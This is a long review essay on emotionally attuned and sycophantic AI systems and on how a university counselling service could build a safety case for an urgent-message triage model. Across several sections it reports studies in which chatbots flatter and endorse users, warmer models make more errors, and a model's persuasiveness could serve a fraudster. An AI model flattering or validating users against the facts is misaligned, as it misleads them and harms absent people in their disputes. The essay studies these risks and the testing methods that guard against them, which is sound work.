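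In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, human raters confirmed that the retrained models' replies were warmer, but the models also made more mistakes. If a company chose between the original and retrained versions by their warmth ratings, it would choose the less accurate one. If it then used those ratings as a training signal, it could strengthen the sycophancy.

A model can also get high empathy ratings while achieving someone else's goal. In the donation experiment, people rated Claude Opus 4.6 as more empathetic than the canvassers, and it also persuaded people to give more money. The money went to a children's charity, but if the model had been working for a fraudster, a high rating wouldn't have revealed that.

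Evidence about symptoms is more useful. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used it improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help, but not that its empathy caused the improvement. Users might have improved because of the therapeutic exercises, or simply because they had something to use while others waited.

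A trial could separate these explanations by giving all patients the same exercises and information, some from a warm chatbot and others from a plain one. After several months, researchers would compare the two groups' symptoms, false beliefs about their condition, and dependence on the chatbot. If patients preferred the warm version but recovered no faster, its warmth could still be worth having, because people may keep using a treatment they like. The warmth would be worth much less if those patients also ended up with more false beliefs.

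## How do these systems change relations between people?

A chatbot that flatters its user can also affect people who never talk to it. Suppose a woman writes, "My sister sold Mum's piano without asking me. I've blocked her number." The chatbot correctly infers that she feels hurt and betrayed. It replies that anyone would feel that way, that her sister broke her trust, and that blocking her was a healthy boundary.

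The woman is the best authority on her own feelings, but the chatbot has only one account of her sister's conduct. The sister may have asked about the piano in a message that the woman never opened, and she may have needed the money for their mother's care. She can't explain this to the chatbot because she doesn't know about the conversation. She knows only that her calls no longer get through. If she describes the quarrel to the same chatbot, it may tell her that she is right too.

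Ifländer and colleagues call this kind of harm "sycophantic triangulation". A friend might also take the woman's side, but may know the sister and will probably hear how the quarrel ends.

### Advice about someone who is absent

The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all four, forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove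 of their actions.

Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the ratings after endorsement minus the ratings after disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
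| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after endorsement.

A warm, human-like style did not significantly change either rating, so making a chatbot sound colder probably wouldn't solve the problem. The experiments varied whether the reply endorsed the user's actions, not how well the model read the user's feelings. They therefore show what validation can do after a correct reading, but they don't show that better reading makes the problem worse. Endorsing replies also mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect.

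The biggest limit of Cheng and colleagues' study is that no one received a neutral reply, so endorsement may have made people surer of themselves, or disapproval may have made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that participants often took neutral replies as endorsement. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable chatbot's users didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral chatbot's users did. The two results can both be right, because blaming someone isn't the same as being unwilling to apologise. But some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may come from the benefit of hearing criticism.

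Criticism isn't always better for the relationship or the user. Forum users had already judged the people in the imagined disputes to be in the wrong. A woman who has left a violent partner may need support for her decision, and a chatbot that urged her to consider his perspective could put her in danger.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the reply. They didn't check whether anyone later apologised, or ask the other people in the real conflicts what happened next. Someone who felt entirely in the right after the chat may still have apologised the next day. To measure harm to the absent person, researchers could recruit both parties to a quarrel, randomly assign one of them to an endorsing, neutral or critical chatbot, and interview both a month later.

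### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues, some of whom had also run the study of warmer models, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A control group used no chatbot for the study.

People who used the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with others. They still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale.

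These differences are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The control group didn't complete the weekly surveys, so the agreeable chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it. Everyday use may also have weaker effects, because the researchers chose topics where agreement could do the most damage, with users considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship.

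The difference in satisfaction seems to arise because users compare the chatbot with other people. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the agreeable chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

In another of the group's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected that making that person understand would take slightly more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. If the woman with the piano feels this way, she may never mention the quarrel to her brother, who could have told her that their sister did ask. The researchers measured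 this reluctance, but not its effect on anyone's family.

### When a model suggests the words

Models can also write part of what people say to each other. The simplest example is the smart reply, which *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* describes as a suggested response that someone can choose instead of typing. The research review *Human 2.0?* reports that smart replies made text conversations faster and, under some conditions, made partners seem friendlier and more cooperative. People sometimes rated a partner lower when they suspected the partner was using AI, even though actual use improved the tone of the conversation.

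Suspicion could matter most when someone apologises, because an apology works partly by showing that the sender has thought about what they did. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites research in which recipients found AI-mediated messages less authentic, especially emotionally charged ones. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If the woman asks a chatbot to write to her sister, it may produce a better apology than she could, but her sister may believe it less.

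The design of AI message suggestions can change who talks to whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had groups of strangers discuss a divisive political topic in four three-minute rounds. People could change groups after each round. Some got no help, while others got suggested messages from GPT-4o. One version suggested messages that argued firmly for the user's own view. The other version's messages also took account of the other members' views and looked for common ground.

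With the second version, people became less likely to end up among those who agreed with them. This sorting, measured on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that people mix regardless of opinion, fell by an average of 0.135. The first version did not significantly change this sorting, but with it the opinions of different groups moved further apart than they did without AI. Few people changed their minds in any condition, so the differences came mainly from which groups people joined.

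The helpful result seems to depend on supplying the words. In a later experiment, Huq and colleagues instead showed people a permanent reminder to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone, and found no detectable effect on sorting. A drawback of supplying the words is that people sent 96% of the suggestions they used unchanged. The results come from half-hour sessions between strangers, and the researchers had told the first assistant to reinforce the user's stance even if it was divisive. An ordinary writing assistant may do less harm, but it usually wouldn't have a survey of everyone's opinions to help it find common ground.

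### Models that moderate, summarise and mediate

A moderation tool that treats negative sentiment as hostility could remove helpful messages. *C3T* (Rafiuddin and Sen, 2026) uses a model to estimate how different kinds of post affect later replies in online threads about rumours. It estimates that corrections and evidence reduce later negativity, while attacks increase it. A correction can itself sound negative, so a moderator should distinguish "that photo is from 2019" from an insult. The estimates come from existing threads rather than an experiment, so they could be wrong if people tend to post corrections in threads that were already calming down.

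Some researchers propose using language models to mediate online arguments instead of deleting posts. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) found that models wrote much longer and less readable messages than human mediators did. The models also asked fewer questions, but were less confrontational. This comparison of wording can't show which messages would calm people down, though someone who is furious may not finish reading a long one.

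Software that summarises a team's mood also acts as an intermediary between colleagues. Suppose seven members of a team write cheerfully about a merger and score 0.5 each, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the eighth fears for her job and scores −0.9. The average is about 0.33, so the software labels the team positive. The label is correct for the average, but a manager who relies on it may fail to speak to the one person who needs a conversation. Brodsky's article describing such tools gives no trial results for them.

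The evidence on mediation is better. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer who said he had received the wrong basketball jersey for his sick nephew. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o always played the buyer, but participants learned this only afterwards. Each dispute had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, a human mediator with no required training, or no mediator.

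| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Chances to speak used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

After the AI mediator's messages, the average score for negative emotion in the seller's writing fell from 0.24 to 0.18. It didn't fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. People may calm down by themselves after an outburst, so the researchers also marked where the AI would have spoken in disputes that had no mediator. The score didn't fall significantly after those points either. When the two sides wanted different things and so had more to trade, the AI seemed to help them find better deals, though this result was only marginally significant.

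The differences in how many disputes ended without agreement could easily be due to chance. The emotion result also depends on another model, GPT-4.1, which scored the sellers' messages for negative emotion by combining anger, sadness and fear. When people rated 50 of the messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's for anger (0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The study therefore gives some evidence that an AI mediator makes people write less angrily, but much weaker evidence that it makes them feel better.

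The human mediators were online workers, so a trained mediator might have done better. Sisters who quarrel also have a history, unlike strangers arguing over a jersey, and may need to express anger before they can settle anything. Still, a mediator gets both sides' accounts, which gives it an advantage over the chatbot in the piano quarrel even if the same model runs both.

### Emotional contagion

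People may also pick up emotion from what they read. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the best-known test, which Facebook ran for one week in 2012. The researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts that about 689,000 users saw in their feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The largest effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations.

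Facebook didn't ask these users whether they wanted to take part. It relied on their agreement to its general data policy, and after public criticism the journal published a statement of concern about consent. The average effect was tiny, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, and a small average can hide a larger effect on someone who is already depressed. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected to manipulating content on such a scale with unknown consequences, and studied ordinary Twitter use instead.

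In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rain to study cause and effect without changing anyone's feed. Rain altered the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. This is fairly good evidence that emotional expression spreads, but weaker evidence that feelings do, because people may match a friend's tone out of politeness.

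Recent experiments with generated text have the same limit. Human 2.0? reports that negative smart replies made conversations more negative, and that AI suggestions also affected the tone of what people wrote themselves. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the conciliatory suggestions also wrote slightly more positive messages of their own, by 0.047 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers measured this with VADER, the word-list scorer that rated Keeman's grief vignettes as slightly positive, so the change may reflect vocabulary more than mood.

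These effects fall far short of changing an election. Ifländer and colleagues cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters, as a case in which emotional influence measurably affected democratic discourse. But whether the firm's profiling changed many votes is disputed, and its work predates today's chatbots.

### One model in many relationships

When several organisations repeat one model's misreading of a person, the repetition can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a tenant writes bluntly, and her landlord, her bank and her son's school all use software that runs on the same model and labels her messages as hostile. A social worker who sees all three labels may think three people noticed the same thing separately.

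Suppose 10% of such writers are hostile, and a model flags 80% of hostile writers and 20% of the others. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three independent flags raise the odds from 1/9 to 64/9, a probability of about 88%. If all three products run on one model that always gives the same answer about her, the second and third flags add no information. The odds are then 4/9, a probability of about 31%, so she is probably not hostile.

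This calculation uses invented figures. Real flags would fall between the two cases, because the tenant's messages differ and the products' instructions may differ too. Inoshita and colleagues measured a shared bias towards the label *disapproval* in models from three companies, so even products built on different models may give the social worker less independent evidence than she expects.

A shared misreading could also become true. If the school repeatedly receives software reports that the tenant is hostile, its staff may answer her coldly, and she may become angry. Ifländer and colleagues argue that when systems keep misreading a group's emotions, the group may face this kind of feedback, but they don't measure it.

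People may also change how they write when they expect software to score them. Some workers have told researchers that they feign cheerfulness for an employer's software, or expect to. These accounts don't show how much people's writing changes or whether the habit carries over to messages to friends. The experiments with suggested replies do measure changes in writing, but those changes come from seeing a model's words, not from expecting a score.

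If people do adapt, the scores could become less useful. Suppose a bank uses software to flag angry complaints and answers those first, because anger is a rough sign of urgency. Of 1,000 complaints, 100 are urgent, and the software flags 80 of these along with 90 of the others, so 47% of its flags are correct. Then customers learn that angry complaints are answered first, and half of the 810 unflagged customers without an urgent problem start writing angrily. The software now flags 575 complaints, of which only 14% are urgent. The 20 customers with urgent problems who write calmly wait behind 575 people instead of 170. They may be calm by temperament, or may not know that anger gets a faster answer. Meanwhile, the bank's staff have become used to customers being angry with them.

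## What should be shown before deployment?

A university counselling service has the same sorting problem as the bank, but a student at the back of its queue may be in danger. Suppose the service gets 20,000 messages a year through an online form, and counsellors read them in order of arrival, within two working days. About 300 of the messages (1.5%) come from students who need to speak to someone the same day. The university wants a language model to move those messages to the front of the queue.

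The university should write a safety case before it switches the model on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. To write one, the university must decide in advance which results would make it abandon the plan.

### The claim

| Part of the case | For the counselling service |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model puts at most 2% of urgent messages in the routine queue, and no student waits longer than at present |
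| Intended users | Counsellors, for messages in English from students aged 18 or over |
| Excluded uses | Replying to students, diagnosis, discipline, decisions about fitness to study, reports to tutors or parents |
| Tolerable error | Apart from the 2%, false alarms on at most 10% of routine messages, or about eight per working day |
| Fallback | Counsellors still read every message within two working days. If the model is unsure about a message, a counsellor reads it the same day. If the model stops working, they go back to order of arrival |

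The figures are illustrative, and a real service would have to weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. Much of the protection here comes from the fallback, because a student whom the model misses waits no longer than now. That holds only if counsellors keep reading the routine queue as quickly and carefully as before, which the extra same-day calls will make harder.

Each of the excluded uses would need a safety case of its own.

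### How many urgent messages a test needs

Suppose the model misses none of 300 urgent messages in a test. It may still miss some in future. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n urgent messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model misses none of 300 messages, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, because a model with a higher miss rate would have no misses less than 5% of the time. For n messages with no misses, the bound is approximately 3/n. When the model does miss some messages, the bound is the miss rate at which that many misses or fewer would occur 5% of the time.

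| Misses among 300 urgent messages | Observed miss rate | Upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The university can therefore accept at most one miss. With three misses, the observed rate would be half the 2% limit, but the true rate could plausibly be above the limit.

A model with a true miss rate of 1% on urgent messages would pass this test, by missing no more than one of 300, only about 20% of the time. With 1,000 urgent messages, the university could accept up to 12 misses, and the same model would pass about 79% of the time. But this service would need more than three years to receive that many. It could pool its messages with those of other universities, though students elsewhere may write differently.

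The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If one student sent ten of the urgent messages, those ten results mostly show how the model reads that student, so it is safer to count students than messages.

### What makes a message urgent

All of this depends on knowing which messages are urgent. In the test by Pinzuti and colleagues, each label recorded the kind of text GPT-3.5 had been told to write, so a high score shows that a model recognises danger as GPT-3.5 portrays it. The university's claim is about real students, so the best standard for judging urgency would be a short structured interview with each student soon after the message arrives.

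Interviewing 20,000 students a year isn't feasible. Instead, two counsellors can label every message independently, without seeing the model's output, and colleagues can phone a random sample of the students. If the callers find students in urgent need whose messages both counsellors had labelled routine, the labels are wrong, and any miss rate calculated from them is too low.

If the callers reach 300 students with "routine" messages and none needs urgent help, the upper bound on the urgent share is again about 1%. With 19,700 routine messages, there could be nearly 200 urgent messages a year that neither counsellor recognised, in addition to the 300 they did. A model that caught all 300 would then catch only about 60% of all urgent messages.

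The callers could narrow this gap by phoning more of the students whose messages made a counsellor hesitate, but closing it would take thousands of calls. Unless the university makes those calls, it should claim only that the model finds the messages that counsellors would judge urgent.

### Accuracy on the service's own messages

A public benchmark can rule out a poor model with little effort, but the university also has to test the model on its own messages, because the mix of messages in a test set can greatly change the result. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest real system to the university's. It reads messages that patients send to a large American telehealth provider and passes possible crises to a specialist team. A list of crisis terms filters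 the messages, and a simple statistical classifier, rather than a language model, scores those that remain.

On 481 past messages, the system's specificity was only 12%, so it flagged nearly all the messages from people who were not in crisis. In live use in October 2022, its specificity was 97% because the messages were much easier to classify, not because the system had improved. To get enough crises into the test, the researchers had collected messages from the week before each recorded crisis, when even harmless messages are often bleak. Live use also includes ordinary messages, such as thanks for an appointment.

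The live results are better evidence, but they contain a discrepancy. Swaminathan and colleagues report that the system detected 97.5% of crises and that its filter wrongly removed four crisis messages, which used phrases missing from its list, such as "tired of being alive". Their table of message characteristics, however, counts 28 crises among the messages the filter removed. If 28 is correct, the filter alone missed 5% of all crises. A language model would probably recognise "tired of being alive", but the university needs to confirm that on its own students' messages.

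A silent trial can test a model before deployment. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for pathologists, describes running a frozen model on live data in the place where people will use it, while clinicians can't see its output and treat patients as usual. *STEP* also cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 in early tests but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney and did no better than guessing. The main cause was the file format of the images. After the researchers corrected this, the AUROC rose to 0.85 on the same images, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The second trial is more convincing because the researchers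 had used the first to find the fault. The counselling service could have a similar problem if its online form cut messages off after 500 characters.

A silent trial is harder to justify when the hidden output concerns someone's safety. The model may flag a student who is in danger today, but no counsellor will read about that student until tomorrow. A clinician from outside the service could check the flags every hour and step in where necessary. This would protect the student, but the trial would no longer measure how long such students wait without the model.

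The silent trial refutes the claim if the model misses clearly more than 2% of urgent messages. If the model misses two or three out of 300, the claim remains unproven, and the university should keep testing.

### Results for each group

The 2% limit applies separately to each group the claim covers, including students who write English as a second language. If they send a tenth of the urgent messages, the service will see about 30 a year from them. With no misses among those 30, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 9.5%, and collecting 300 messages would take ten years. Refuting the claim can take fewer messages than supporting it. If the true miss rate were 2%, three or more misses among 30 would occur only about 2% of the time, so three misses would be enough to refute the claim for this group.

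Published figures can make small groups look better tested than they are. Kwong and colleagues report that their final model detected 100% of the obstructed kidneys in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but the trial included only six such kidneys. By the formula above, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

Swaminathan and colleagues provide more information about patients aged 18 to 21, the age of many students. Their system detected 97.6% of crises in this group, but there were only about 40 crises, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 87.1% to 99.9%. The published evidence from the closest real system is therefore compatible with missing about one in eight crises among patients of this age.

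The university could pool urgent messages from second-language writers with those from many other universities. Otherwise, it should leave these students out of the claim and have a counsellor read their messages the same day. The students would then lose nothing by being excluded, as long as the service has enough staff to read the messages that quickly.

### Calibration and abstention

The model gives each message a probability of being urgent, and the service sends every message above a cut-off to the front of the queue. To check calibration, the service can group messages from the silent trial by probability and count how many in each group were urgent. Swaminathan and colleagues found that their system's probabilities were reasonable below 10% and above 50% but too high in between. One likely reason is that crises made up almost a third of its training messages but only about 0.5% of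 messages in live use.

Counsellors waste time when the model's probabilities are too high, and students end up in the wrong queue when they are too low. Suppose 15,000 messages fall below the cut-off, and the model gives them an average probability of 0.02% of being urgent. If the probabilities are accurate, about three of the messages will be urgent. If ten are, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the service can't trust the cut-off.

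Abstention needs its own test, because a model can reach any miss rate by abstaining on enough difficult messages. The service should first decide how many extra messages it can read on the same day, say four per working day, or 1,000 a year. During the silent trial, the software should also record the label the model would have chosen if it could not abstain. If those labels are wrong for 20% of the messages on which it abstained and for 3% of the others, the model is setting aside the right messages. If the two error rates are about the same, abstention is no better than choosing messages to double-check at random.

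Having the model abstain when its answers to a repeated question differ may not work well, because Inoshita and colleagues found that this variation poorly predicts which messages people disagree about. The service should also compare abstention rates between groups. A high rate for second-language writers does them no harm if abstention brings a counsellor sooner, but it does harm them if staff leave "unsure" messages waiting.

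### Whether the right thing happens next

A correct label helps only if someone acts on it. In the telehealth system, the software posted each flagged message to the crisis team's Slack channel. The median time between a patient sending a message and a specialist dealing with it was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Nearly all of that delay came from the software, since specialists usually responded within a minute of the post. Before the system, responses took more than nine hours on average. The improvement is probably large, though comparing an average with a median may exaggerate it, because a few very long waits raise an average much more than a median. The researchers didn't measure whether faster contact led to fewer suicide attempts or hospital admissions.

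The university can test its own chain of events with drills. Staff would send realistic test messages through the form at awkward times, such as a Saturday night in August, and record whether anyone rings the number given. A single failure can refute the claim if the failure has a systematic cause, such as having no counsellor on duty that month.

Drills should run on the service's ordinary computers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language model that gave clinicians feedback during visits at clinics run by Penda. Researchers observing the clinicians found that the clinics' systems were often too slow for the feedback to arrive in time, a problem that earlier testing had not revealed.

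Counsellors can also try to make the model fail, a practice known as red-teaming. Sentio has recruited dozens of clinicians to do this with language models in simulated suicidal crises, and plans to publish the resulting data for developers to use. At the university, a counsellor might hide a disclosure in a request for an essay extension, or phrase it as a joke. If the model misses 40 of 200 such disclosures, that doesn't mean it would miss 20% of real ones, because the counsellors were looking for weaknesses. But if it labels every message that mentions an essay as routine, real students will trigger the same fault, and the university shouldn't deploy the model until the developer has fixed it.

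### Long exchanges and simulated students

Some students write to the service for months. Suppose one writes in October that she can't sleep and in November that she has stopped going to lectures. In December she writes, "I've handed my room keys back early. Thank you all for being so kind." A counsellor who saw only the last message might assume she was going home for Christmas.

To test for this, the university can give the model exchanges with the same final message but different histories. The claim fails if the history makes no difference to the label, or if the model misses urgent messages more often in long exchanges than in short ones. Either could happen if the software passes only the latest message to the model.

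Real exchanges of this kind are rare and very private, so researchers often have a language model play the user, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did. The best-documented example for suicide risk is VERA-MH, an open-source test suite from the mental-health company Spring Health. It tests chatbots that talk to users, and the university has ruled out using its model that way. If the university later wanted its model to reply to students, it would need a new safety case, and VERA-MH would be a reasonable place to start.

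*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2026 version of a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. A language model plays 100 invented people, 90 of them at low, medium or high risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Another model then judges whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, so developers can see exactly which behaviour lost marks. Testing one company's chatbot costs about $220.

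*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version against clinicians' ratings. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three rating each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1. A judge model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The judge model rated the chatbot as having failed, in a potentially harmful way, to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in half of the conversations.

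Those agreement figures are good, but they average over mild and serious faults. The four judge models tested caught only 77 to 85% of what the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. A chatbot could therefore pass with roughly one in five of its most serious failures undetected. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one saw best practice where the other saw high potential for harm. The researchers and the clinicians worked for Spring Health, and the researchers call for outside validation of newer versions.

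The usual objection to simulated patients is that they don't behave like real ones, and Bentley and colleagues provide evidence for it. They instructed each simulated user to be guarded, moderately open or very open about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians' ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, barely more often than the one in three expected from guessing. The simulated users' communication style scored 2.9 out of 5 for realism. This is a serious weakness because guarded people are the hardest to detect, and nobody can be sure that the test includes enough of them.

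Belli and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The test is only in English, its invented people mostly reflect American life, and it doesn't cover what a company does outside the chat, such as alerting a person. Each conversation also starts from scratch, so the test couldn't reproduce the student's messages from October to December.

Simulated users can still expose failures. If a chatbot gives a simulated student dangerous advice, its developer has found a problem to fix, even if the student was not very realistic. The university learns much less when the chatbot does well. It could check how realistic the simulated exchanges are by mixing them with real ones, used with the students' consent, and asking counsellors to tell them apart.

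### Whether counsellors catch the model's mistakes

The fallback depends on counsellors noticing an urgent message in the routine queue. But they may read it less carefully because the model has already labelled it routine. If so, the model could make the service worse at finding students in danger, even though a person still reads every message.

The university can measure this by giving counsellors a set of past messages that includes urgent ones labelled "routine". Only half of the counsellors would see the labels. The claim fails if they recognise clearly fewer of the urgent messages than the other half. The set should include messages that were difficult for the model, since an obviously urgent message with the wrong label is much easier to catch than the mistakes the model will make in practice.

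For the same reason, the university's test has to count how many urgent messages get past both the model and the counsellors, rather than multiply their error rates. If the model misses 5% of urgent messages and counsellors overlook 20%, independent errors would let 1% past both. But a dry, understated message may mislead both the model and the counsellor, so the real share could be higher.

Test conditions should also resemble a normal working day. A counsellor who knows she is in an experiment and has 40 messages to read will probably do better than one who has just seen 500 correct "routine" labels in a row. Hiding a few test messages in the real queue would be more realistic, though each one takes time from a student who is waiting.

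### From silent trials to randomised trials

| Method | What a bad result reveals | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | The model fails on well-known examples | Whether it works on this service's messages |
| Simulated users | It mishandles a plausible exchange | How often this happens with real people |
| Expert red-teaming | It has a weakness that specialists can reproduce | Weaknesses they didn't think of |
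| Silent trial | It misses real urgent messages | What people do once they see its output |
| Randomised trial | Students fare no better, or fare worse | Rare harms, slow harms and later versions |

Randomised trials are expensive, so it makes sense to screen out poor models with cheaper tests first. *AI as an intervention* recommends using a silent trial to measure something closely related to the outcome that matters. But *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) warns that success in a silent trial does not by itself justify live use, because people's reactions to a system are part of its effect.

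The university could randomly assign weeks to the model or to the old procedure, and compare how long urgent students waited to speak to someone. At Penda's clinics, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic saw the model's alerts, while the software recorded the alerts for the others without showing them. The university could likewise record which students its model would have flagged in the weeks without it. The trial would refute the claim if the students it flags were reached no sooner with the model, or if everyone else waited longer.

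Dartmouth College's trial of Therabot is the leading example for chatbots that treat people. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot immediately, and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. For the first four weeks, daily prompts encouraged people to use Therabot, and for the next four they could continue using it without prompts. On average, they used it for about six hours.

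Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among users of the chatbot Therabot, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These figures overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is still a good result, but the waiting-list group improved more than two-fifths as much as the Therabot group. The two sources also describe the participants differently. Dartmouth says they were diagnosed, while Psychiatric News says they reported their own symptoms.

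The trial also tested Therabot under close supervision. Researchers reviewed the conversations, and the app offered people in crisis a button to call emergency services or a hotline. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. At that rate, a service with 10,000 users would need about 2,600 interventions over a similar period. The trial is therefore not evidence that the same chatbot would be safe if a company released it without the staff. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

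A trial with 106 users could not rule out a serious harm rate of nearly 3%, even with nobody seriously harmed. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, and Heinz and colleagues call for one in which every participant gets some intervention. Other researchers have tried this. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared two versions of the chatbot Woebot, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules, among 160 people who did not know which version they had. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. That design can show whether a specialised chatbot adds anything for people who could already use ChatGPT.

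### Harms that outlast the trial

The Woebot trial lasted two weeks with no follow-up, and the Therabot trial lasted eight weeks. Neither could detect a dependence that takes a year to develop. If people also fail to notice slow changes in their own feelings, as Ifländer and colleagues fear, asking them more questions at week eight wouldn't help.

A sorting model can also do harm slowly. Over two years, students may learn which phrases get a same-day call, as the bank's customers did, and counsellors who rely on the model may get worse at spotting quiet distress. The university could turn the model off for one week in ten, chosen at random, for as long as it uses the system. If counsellors were slower or less accurate in those weeks than before the launch, that would be evidence that they had lost skill.

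This only partly answers the objection. The model-free weeks can't show what students would have written if the model had never existed, since students don't know which weeks are model-free. The problem is harder for companion chatbots, because a company can't easily keep a group of people away from all chatbots for several years, and it learns of a slow harm only after many people have suffered it. A company can limit how many people are harmed by releasing the chatbot to a small group and following them for a year before expanding. This doesn't prevent the harm, and companies have a commercial reason not to wait.

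### When the model changes

An update can make all this evidence out of date. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new versions of their models, organisations edit the instructions they give a model, and the documents it draws on change. If the provider updates the model every three months, the university will never finish a year-long silent trial of a single version. Belli and colleagues warn that a company can also change the software around a model without renaming it, so even a fixed version number may not be enough.

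If the university keeps the messages from its silent trial, it can test a new version faster than the first. In an afternoon, it can run the new version on all 300 urgent messages and several thousand routine ones, and a counsellor can then check every label that changed. The university would then run the new version silently for a few weeks, in case students' messages have changed too, before showing its labels to one team of counsellors and later to all of them. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in cardiology. The software logs the model version behind every output. If performance falls below a set level, the model goes back into silent testing, and if the problem persists, the hospital restores an earlier version.

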